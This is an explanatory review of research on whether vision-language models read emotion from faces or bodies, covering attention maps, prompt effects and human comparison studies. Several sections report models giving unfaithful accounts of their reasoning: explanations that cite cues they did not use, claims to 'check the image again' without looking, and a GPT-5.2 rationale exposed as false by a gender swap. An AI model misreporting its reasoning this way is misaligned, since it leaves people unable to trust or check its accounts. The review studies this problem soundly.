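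There is some direct evidence that training data affect which emotions models recognise, but not that they affect which parts of the picture models use. The red-circle study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL did better on emotions whose names are common in English books, with correlations of about 0.8 across the 11 emotions. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 for happiness and 0.09 for helplessness. Further training Qwen2.5-VL on equal numbers of clips for each emotion spread its answers more evenly across emotions and improved its results on rare ones.

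The same researchers do attribute another weakness to architecture. Shuffling a video's frames hardly changed the scores of vision-language models, though it clearly lowered those of two specialised video classifiers. But a model may ignore frame order because it seldom needed that order in training, so this inference has the same gap as the one about faces.

To find out whether training data cause a face bias, researchers could train Llama-3.2-11B further on photographs in which the posture reveals the emotion and the face doesn't. They would then test it on photographs of new people, covering the face in some and the body in others. If the trained model used the body much better, its architecture could not have been the obstacle. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the training might have been too short or the photographs too few.

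## What models say they relied on

Most vision-language models will explain an answer if the user asks. They generate the explanation word by word, just as they generate the answer, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the computation behind the answer. An explanation that cites clenched fists is therefore a claim about what the model relied on, and researchers have to test it.

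### The body parts the models named

Saim and colleagues counted mentions of body parts in the texts their structured prompt produced for HECO photographs. The table gives each group's share of all mentions.

| Group | Faces visible | Faces covered |
|---|---|---|
| Head and face | 40.63% | 4.71% |
| Limbs | 17.14% | 50.18% |
| Torso | 13.21% | 22.98% |
| Internal or conceptual | 13.88% | 8.05% |
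| Other | 15.13% | 14.07% |

With faces visible, the most common words were "eye" (14.45%) and "mouth" (9.66%). With faces covered, they were "hand" (21.82%) and "arm" (18.62%).

Because the shares add up to 100%, fewer mentions of the face would raise the other shares even if the models wrote nothing new about the body. Leaving the head and face out of both columns removes this effect. Limbs then rise from 29% to 53% of the remaining mentions, but the torso rises only from 22% to 24%. So the models mentioned arms and hands relatively more, while most of the torso's apparent gain came from the drop in face mentions.

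Part of the shift probably comes from the models following instructions. The prompt required them to name body parts, and for pictures with covered faces it also told them not to focus on the face or the masked region. Giving that second instruction with the faces visible would show how much it matters. If limbs then made up 48% of mentions, the instruction alone could account for nearly the whole change.

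Some of the words can't describe anything visible in the images. "Heart" was the third most common body part when faces were visible, at 9.29%. The prompt included an instruction to describe internal sensations and gave "My heart raced" as an example. For the photograph of the jumping snowboarder, the model wrote a first-person story with a pounding heart and a rush through the veins. The story follows the instructions, but counting its nouns doesn't show what led the model to answer "happiness".

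Saim and colleagues suggest that the remaining mentions of facial parts reflect a bias toward faces. But "head" alone accounts for 1.80 of the 4.71 points, and the tilt of a head is often visible even when a box hides the face. They also note that the face detector missed some faces.

### Why the counts and the maps do not conflict

Saim and colleagues conclude from these counts that the structured prompt "redirects model attention" from the face to other body parts. But they saw no increase in attention to the body in their attention maps when the face was covered.

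The maps come from the bare question and the counts from the structured prompt, and a model could easily attend little to the body with one prompt and describe it at length with another. The two results may also come from different models. The maps show Llama-3.2-11B, but the table of counts doesn't name a model, and the outputs stored in the study's code repository are from Gemini.

Even with the same model and prompt, the two methods would measure different things. A model might write "clenched fists" because it attended to the tokens at the fists, or because it attended to a neighbouring token where the encoder had mixed in information about the fists. It might also write the phrase because captions in its training data often describe angry people as having clenched fists. The fists would be bright on the map only in the first case.

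So it doesn't follow from the counts that attention moved to the body, or from the maps that the models made up their descriptions. The rise in F1 on covered faces with the structured prompt is better evidence that the models used something other than the face, because F1 measures the models' answers. To connect the words to attention, the team could have mapped attention under the structured prompt as the model wrote "hand" or "shoulder".

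### GPT-4o's account of its cues

Tsangko and colleagues, who studied the effect of visible teeth, also asked GPT-4o to describe each face. Each reply listed an emotion, then features such as eyebrow position, lip position and eye openness, and finally numbers for valence (how positive the expression is) and arousal (how intense it is).

The researchers then used linear regression to predict valence and arousal from the reported features. Raised eyebrows had the largest positive coefficient for valence, at 0.64, followed by relaxed eyebrows at 0.39 and slightly open lips at 0.30. Forehead wrinkles had a coefficient of −0.39. Wide-open eyes had the largest coefficient for arousal, at 0.25. The features explained 72% of the variation in valence and 77% of the variation in arousal, which the researchers describe as a high degree of internal consistency.

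All of these values come from the same reply, so the regression measures how well one part of GPT-4o's text predicts another. Suppose the model inferred the emotion from the mouth alone and then filled in the eyebrows and valence that usually go with that emotion, such as raised eyebrows and 0.85 for happiness, or furrowed eyebrows and −0.6 for anger. The regression would find a strong effect of eyebrows, even though the eyebrows in the photographs did not influence the answer.

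The prompt's example answer started with "Happiness" and included raised eyebrows and a valence of 0.85. Standard descriptions of facial expressions associate happiness with raised cheeks and lip corners, and raised eyebrows with surprise, so the large coefficient may partly reflect the example. GPT-4o also had to state whether its reasoning had mentioned teeth, but the prompt forbade explanations, so the reply contained no reasoning to check. A "yes" was associated with a valence 0.28 higher.

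A model's account can also be consistent but wrong about the picture. GPT-4o's reports of whether teeth were visible matched the human annotation 69% of the time. When it reported teeth that the annotator hadn't marked, it mostly answered "happiness", and its average recall for emotions was 33%, compared with 48% when it correctly reported visible teeth. Tsangko and colleagues infer that the model takes visible teeth to mean a smile, and a smile to mean happiness. But the emotion came first in the reply, so the model may instead have chosen happiness and then reported teeth to match.

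Measures of agreement between an explanation and an answer have the same limit. *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025) scores how often the emotion in a model's explanation matches the emotion it predicts. A mismatch reveals a problem, but a model can score perfectly by generating explanations to fit whatever labels it predicts.

### Removing a cue and reading the new explanation

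A stronger test is to remove a cue and check whether the explanation stops mentioning it. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this inside a system they built for faces, described in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. One network estimates which facial muscle movements are present, such as a raised brow, and predicts the emotion from them. A small language model (0.8 billion parameters) then writes an explanation that names the movements.

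When the researchers set a relevant movement to zero inside the system, the explanation dropped it only 6% of the time. They attribute this to the language model having learned which movements usually occur together and which go with each emotion. Suppressing the names of inactive movements during writing raised the figure to 62%. The original result is a clear case of an explanation that doesn't reflect the evidence behind the prediction, but separate parts of this system make the prediction and write the explanation, so a large model that does both might do better.

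Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, developed a version for ordinary vision-language models that needs no access to their internals:

1. The model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer.
2. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes one of those features and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
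4. The model answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation each fit the change.

An edit scores 1 if both fit and 0 otherwise. On 120 questions about everyday photographs, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama-3.2-11B, the model behind the emotion maps, to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the features and judged the results, but only 0.555 when Qwen3-235B did both.

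This version assumed that changing a cited feature should change the model's output. But if two cues are each sufficient, a model can accurately cite both and still give the same answer when one is removed. The larger study that followed, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the removed feature. It also checks automatically that each edit changed the intended part of the picture and little else.

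Gemini 2.5 Flash again had the best score, 0.60, among six models tested on 300 pictures. After the first edit, its answers fitted the new picture 71% of the time and its explanations 61%, so in at least a tenth of cases the answer was right for the edited picture but the explanation wasn't. The automatic judge seems reasonably reliable. Two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits, and its score matched theirs on 83 of those 88.

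A model can fail the test for more than one reason. In one example, the editor replaced a racket's strings with a solid surface, and the model kept its answer and still cited the strings. It may have used the strings the first time and then missed the edit, or it may never have used them. Ding and colleagues also point out that passing the test means only that they found no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

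### Claiming to look again

Many models write things like "let me check the figure again" while working on a problem. To test whether they really look again, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, made 800 pairs of similar-looking images, mostly diagrams and charts, for which the same question has different answers. Halfway through a model's reasoning about the first image, they added a sentence about checking the image again, swapped in the second image, and let the model continue.

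The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 15 models. The "thinking" versions are trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Ordinary test | Image swapped | Image swapped and user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

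The second images weren't much harder, since no model's scores on the two sets differed by more than 6.3 points when it saw each image separately. The large thinking model could notice the swap, because it recovered almost completely when a user told it to check, but it didn't do so when it only stated that it was checking. The inserted sentence didn't cause the failures either, since the two thinking models scored about 35% when the researchers instead swapped the image at a point where the model had written such a phrase itself.

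Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In one layer of the large thinking model, attention to the image rose by 1.07 after the model's own statement and by 2.21 after the user's instruction. But attention started lower in the second case, so the levels afterwards were closer, at 2.41 and 2.85. Two layers later, the levels were practically the same (1.20 and 1.21), although accuracy was 34.1% in one case and 85.4% in the other, so the total amount of attention to the image can't be the whole explanation.

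Further support comes from an intervention that doubled the attention weights on the image, which raised the smaller thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, about halfway back to its ordinary score.

The experiment shows that a model's statement about looking can be false, but the conditions are unusual because the model has already written a page of reasoning about a picture that is no longer there. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers kept more of that reasoning. The experiment also doesn't test the first description, which the model may well have based on the first image. When a model explains an emotion, "looking at her shoulders again, I see tension" may add nothing to what it had already written, even if its original remark about the shoulders was accurate.

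### The right region and the wrong words

*SPD-Faith Bench* tests models' explanations with spot-the-difference puzzles. It has 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in an object's colour, position or presence. A model can't guess these differences from general knowledge.

On pairs of pictures with two to five differences, GLM-4.5V, the best of 12 models, detected that something had changed 92.5% of the time but scored 58.3% for faithful reasoning. GPT-4o's scores were 82.0% and 39.3%. The paper calls this gap "seeing but lying", but detecting that two pictures differ is easier than describing every difference. GLM-4.5V scored only about 70 (F1) for identifying which objects had changed and how, so much of the gap may come from differences it never found. The faithfulness score also measures whether the reasoning matches the pictures. A model that mistakes a red car for an orange one and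 reports orange has made an error, but its report may be faithful to what it computed.

The models also gave contradictory answers. On hard pairs with a single difference, GPT-4o gave incompatible answers to "same?" and "different?" 22.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% on easy pairs. In each of these cases, at least one answer must be wrong, regardless of the explanation given with it.

The paper compares attention maps with the model's explanations and gives examples of two kinds of failure, but doesn't count how often each occurs. In one, the map is dark where the pictures differ, and the model seems to guess. In the other, the map is bright in the right place, but the explanation describes the object wrongly. The examples show that an attention map can't verify an explanation, because a map with a bright hand would fit "clenched fist" and "relaxed hand" equally well.

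### From explanations to experiments

Unreliable explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. They gave 18 language models short descriptions, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is

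G = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation fixed a fifth of the errors, so G is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

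Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The explanation sounds reasonable, but when the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men, which showed that the explanation was wrong.

These tasks used only text, where "age" in an explanation refers to one entry in the description. "Tense posture" in a photograph is much vaguer, so the results may not carry over to emotion recognition, although the approach does. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) extends the approach by training language models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and reports that their predictions improved substantially.

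A researcher could ask a model which cues led it to answer "fear" and whether it would still give that answer without them. If the model cites raised shoulders, the researcher could edit the photograph to lower the shoulders in one copy, relax the face in another, and do both in a third, since either cue may be enough for "fear" by itself. A fourth copy, with an equally large change to something else the model didn't mention, would show how much editing alone affects the answer. If the model cites the shoulders across many pictures but changes its answer only when the face changes, its explanations omit its dependence on faces, and counting the body parts they mention would not reveal it.

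## How models compare with people

People may also depend heavily on the face, so a model that does so isn't necessarily making a mistake. People are a natural standard of comparison, especially because human observers labeled the images in HECO and EMOTIC. But how much people rely on the face varies with the picture and the task, and they often misjudge what they relied on.

### Faces and bodies at moments of intense emotion

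In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), the psychologists Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov found that the body can matter more than the face when an emotion is very strong. They used photographs of people in pain, pleasure, victory, defeat, grief and joy, including professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point.

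In the first experiment in Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), one group of 15 people saw only faces, another saw only bodies, and a third saw both. The people who saw only faces did no better than guessing, while the other two groups were far more accurate.

People also rated the tennis players from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), with 5 as neutral. They gave winners and losers different ratings when they could see the body, with or without the face. When they saw only faces, they rated winners and losers as equally negative.

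The researchers then put faces from one extreme on bodies from the other, such as a winner's face on a loser's body. People usually chose the emotion that matched the body. In a third experiment, people saw the positive faces as negative even more often than they did the negative faces. In the last experiment, the researchers had people imitate the winning and losing faces and put these posed versions on the players' bodies. The body again influenced the answers more than the face did.

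Of the people who saw both face and body, 53% said they had relied on the face. The researchers also described the pictures to a group who never saw them. In this group, 80% expected to rely on the face alone and 20% expected to use both face and body. People's accounts of how they read emotions therefore need testing, just as a model's explanations do.

### How far the result generalises

The finding about bodies is more secure than the finding about faces. FORRT's atlas of replications lists two attempts to repeat *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions*. The first, by Camerer and colleagues in 2018, again found different ratings for winning and losing bodies. The second was a series of five experiments by Pillaud and colleagues in 2026. FORRT records its result as mixed, although the experiments reproduced the effect on positive and negative ratings.

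People can get some information about emotion from faces alone. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, participants judged whether a tennis player's face was positive or negative. They were right about 63% of the time for losers and 62% for winners, compared with 50% for guessing.

The face can also have a large influence when people see it with a body. In *Face-body integration of intense emotional expressions of victory and defeat*, 15 participants rated how positive the face looked in matched and recombined pictures. The table gives the average ratings.

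| | Winning body | Losing body |
|---|---|---|
| Winning face | 6.82 | 5.51 |
| Losing face | 5.32 | 3.78 |

A winning body raised the rating by 1.4 points compared with a losing one, averaged over both faces, and a winning face raised it by 1.6 points, averaged over both bodies. The face mattered about as much as the body, perhaps because participants were rating the face. In a similar experiment with 32 people, reported in *Can We Distinguish Emotions from Faces?*, the ratings depended mostly on the body.

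Winners' and losers' faces do differ physically. For *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015), trained coders recorded four facial movements in 176 of the tennis photographs. They found smiles on 27.3% of winners and 10.2% of losers, and wide-open mouths on 53.4% of winners and 31.8% of losers. A formula based on these two movements classified 65.3% of the faces correctly, though that is probably a little high because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same pictures.

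The researchers then tried to help people use the difference. They correctly told 25 participants that more expressive faces were more likely to come from positive situations, told another 25 the opposite, and told a third group of 25 nothing. No group rated winners differently from losers. The researchers deliberately didn't mention smiles or open mouths, so more specific advice might have worked.

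All these experiments used single frames from extreme moments, when a face may be hard to read because its muscles are so active. They also assume that winners feel good and losers feel bad, as *Compositionality in the language of emotion* points out. A player who has just won a point might be expressing aggression or relief. Posed expressions can give the opposite result, with faces easier to read than bodies. The everyday photographs in HECO and EMOTIC include many milder emotions, so we can't infer from the tennis results how informative the faces in them are.

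### Where people look and what they use

Kret, Stekelenburg and colleagues (2013), in *Perception of Face and Body Expressions Using Electromyography, Pupillometry and Gaze Measures*, tracked the eyes of 37 students as they judged anger, fear and happiness. The pictures combined posed faces and bodies that showed the same emotion or different ones. When asked to judge the face, the students spent 59% of their looking time on it and 9% on the body. When asked to judge the body, they spent 58% on it and still 23% on the face.

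The body affected how the students judged faces even when they hardly looked at it. They recognised 94.6% of fearful faces on fearful bodies but only 85.7% on angry or happy bodies. The face also affected how they judged bodies. They recognised 81% of happy bodies with a happy face and 72% with an angry or fearful one.

A person can look at a face and still see the posture, because outlines and limbs are visible in peripheral vision. Fine details such as the shape of the mouth usually require a direct look. So a person's gaze may strongly favor the face even if the body determines the judgement. A model's attention map has a similar weakness, since a token at the face's position can hold information from other patches.

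The study doesn't show how people divide their looking time when they want to know what someone feels, because the students were always told to judge either the face or the body. A model asked "What is the emotion displayed in the image?" gets no such instruction, so neither 59% nor 23% is the right human figure to compare it with.

### How well people read bodies without faces

People recognised the emotion in 92.5% of the blurred-face postures in BEAST, which Beatrice de Gelder and Jan Van den Stock introduced in *The Bodily Expressive Action Stimulus Test (BEAST)* (2011). Kret and colleagues also showed their students BEAST bodies on their own, using only male actors and three emotions. The students recognised the emotion in 86.5% of the bodies and 98.5% of the isolated faces.

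This result is lower even though the students had fewer options and the researchers had picked pictures that earlier observers recognised more than 80% of the time. The choice of emotions may explain part of the difference. According to *Emotional Body-Word Conflict Evokes Enhanced N450 and Slow Potential*, sadness is the easiest of the four BEAST emotions to recognise and happiness the hardest. The students judged no sad bodies and recognised only 75.7% of the happy ones.

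The best available score for Llama-3.2-11B on bodies without faces comes from BESST, which has seven labels. To allow for the different number of options, one can calculate

score above guessing = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of options. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Pictures | Who answered | Options | Correct | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
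| BEAST | People | 4 | 92.5% | 0.90 |
| BEAST, male actors, no sadness | People | 3 | 86.5% | 0.80 |
| BESST | Llama-3.2-11B | 7 | 44.9% | 0.36 |

The figure for Llama is its average recall with the structured prompt. The correction accounts for the advantage of having fewer labels to guess from, but not for the difficulty of distinguishing more emotions. BESST includes disgust and surprise, which people might easily confuse with fear when they can't see a face. The gap between 0.90 and 0.36 therefore exaggerates, by an unknown amount, how far the model is behind people. A fair comparison needs human answers to the same 1,129 photographs with the same seven labels.

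*Turn to me*, a study of brain responses, describes BESST as containing 4,490 pictures, made up of photographs of real bodies and computer-generated faces. Researchers could also use it to test people and models on the faces and bodies separately, then check whether the gap between the two scores is larger for the models. If people scored 80% on faces and 70% on bodies, and a model scored 75% and 40%, the model would be disproportionately weak on bodies.

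In the one direct comparison, a conference poster titled *When the Body Speaks and the Tone Echoes*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2025) gave three Gemini models and people multiple-choice questions about voices and bodily gestures. The models matched people on voices but did worse on gestures. This suggests that the models were worse than people at reading bodies, but not necessarily because they gave too much weight to faces. They may just be bad at interpreting movement.

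### Attention maps compared with human gaze

Researchers have also compared models' attention maps with records of where people looked. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* did this for a social task (saying what someone in the picture was paying attention to) and a description task.

The measure was a rank correlation, which is high when the parts of a picture rank in nearly the same order on both maps. Two people's gaze maps correlated at only 0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the description task, so the researchers treated these values as 100%.

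| Map | Social task | Description task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% |
| Attention of Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% |
| A blurred spot on every face | 87% | 79% |
| The outlines of all people | 98% | 80% |
| Average gaze on the other pictures | 74% | 94% |

The last three maps involve no vision-language model. In the social task, the spots on faces matched human gaze about as well as Molmo's attention did. In the description task, a map of where people usually looked in the other photographs, mostly near the centre, also matched about as well as Molmo's attention. Molmo's maps still reached 78% and 89% after a correction for the preference for the centre, so that preference does not fully explain their match with human gaze.

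These scores come from one attention head per model. The researchers chose the head that best matched human gaze, out of 784 in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5, and tested it on pictures they hadn't used to choose it. The result shows that each model contains a head with human-like attention, but not that this head influences the model's answers. An average over all heads, like the one in the emotion maps, could match human gaze much less closely.

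The researchers also trained four small captioning models. Two of them reached 81% to 89% even though they spread their attention almost evenly over the image. People's gaze was much more concentrated, as if they had looked at only 18 to 26 of the 196 patches. A rank correlation ignores this difference because it uses only the order of the patches, so a nearly uniform map can score well if its tiny variations are in the right places.

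### Attention maps and stated locations

A model can also list the places in a picture where it would look. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Han Zhang (2026) prompted Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B to do this for 4,887 photographs. One task was to look for an object such as a bottle, and the other was to imagine studying the picture for a memory test. Ten people had done each task while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

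Zhang collected 20 answers per picture, turned the first five points of each answer into a map, and compared it with the human gaze map. He also made maps from attention inside the language model. The table gives the average correlations with human gaze.

| Task | Qwen, stated | Qwen, attention | Gemma, stated | Gemma, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
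| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Memory, same pictures as first row | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Memory, same pictures as second row | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The stated locations matched people better than the attention maps did in every case, even though Zhang chose the maps' layers by how well they matched human gaze on 54 other pictures and removed two corners where attention sinks appeared. The comparison is not entirely even, because the stated maps combine 20 answers while the attention maps come from a single run.

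The better match doesn't make the stated locations a more accurate record of what the model used. The memory prompt asked for places "you would naturally look at", and a model could answer from general knowledge of what people find interesting. When the object was absent, Qwen often concluded this first and then listed places where the object might have been, so the list can't have been a record of a search that led to the conclusion.

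The photographs contain no people, so they can't be used to test for a preference for faces. But the attention maps did change with the task. When the object was present, Qwen's search maps correlated at 0.53 with people's gaze during a search and at only 0.13 with their gaze during the memory task. To make the search maps, Zhang took the attention from the name of the object and subtracted the attention from the rest of the prompt. Doing the same with the word "emotion" would help show whether the face preference in Llama-3.2-11B is related to emotion.

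### A human-like map can still be unfaithful

How closely a model seems to match people also depends on how researchers make its map. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) compared several kinds of heat map for Qwen2.5-VL-32B with maps of the regions people considered important for answering questions about images. Raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.015 with the human maps. The GLIMPSE method, which combines attention with gradients and gives more weight to deeper layers, reached 0.250. Without the extra weight on deeper layers, its correlation was −0.167. Because all these maps describe the same model, a low correlation may be due more to the mapping method than to the model.

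Shen also ran deletion tests, removing up to 30% of the image in the order given by each map. The score is the model's average remaining confidence, where 1 means no loss and 0 means its confidence with a fully blurred image. Raw attention scored 0.723, GLIMPSE 0.617 and the human maps 0.589, so in this test the human maps were better than raw attention at finding the parts of the image the model relied on.

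So a map that matches human attention can be faithful, presumably because people and models often need the same evidence. But the match alone doesn't prove that the map is faithful. In one of Shen's examples, the model was asked what type of tennis court a picture showed. People focused on the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the clay and the lines, and the model correctly answered clay. Moving the highlight to the player would make the map more human-like but probably a worse account of the model's answer.

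An emotion map might highlight a face, where people also look, even though the model bases its prediction on a raised hand. Comparing the map with human gaze can't reveal this error, so the comparison measures the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

### Two standards for calling a preference a bias

A model's preference for the face can count as a bias because it differs from people's, or because it makes poor use of the available cues. These two standards can lead to opposite conclusions.

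To apply the first, researchers would ask people and the model the same question about the same pictures, and measure how much the face and the body influence the answers of each. The recombined tennis pictures offer a simple way to do this. In the experiment where people rated the face, changing the face moved the rating by 1.6 points and changing the body moved it by 1.4, so the face accounted for 53% of the combined effect. If the face accounted for 90% of the effect on a model's ratings, the model would be more face-dependent than those participants. But the 53% applies only to this task, and would probably be lower if people rated the whole person.

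The second standard depends on how informative each cue is. Suppose a tennis player's face alone indicates the right answer 65% of the time and the body alone 90%, and that their errors are independent. When the two cues agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the body is right 83% of the time, so following the body is the best strategy. For posed pictures like those of Kret and colleagues, where people recognised isolated faces better than isolated bodies, following the face would usually be better.

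People can miss information in a face. Their ratings failed to separate winners' faces from losers', although two facial movements were enough to classify 65% of the faces correctly. A model that used those movements would rightly differ from people, and training it to imitate their ratings could make it less accurate.

For HECO and EMOTIC, the two standards are harder to separate because observers supplied the correct answers. In the tennis pictures, the correct answer is whether the player won the point, which doesn't depend on an observer's opinion.

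The face preference in Llama-3.2-11B's attention maps can't yet be called a bias by the first standard, because nobody has compared the model with people judging emotion in the same photographs. The Gemini results on gestures show that models can be worse than people at reading bodies, but not how much weight the models give to faces.

By the second standard, the models used the cues poorly when the faces in HECO were covered and the prompt was plain, since the structured prompt raised their scores considerably on the same pictures. It helped much less when the faces were visible, so there is only weak evidence that the models fail to use helpful body cues in that case. They may still have missed some of those cues with both prompts.
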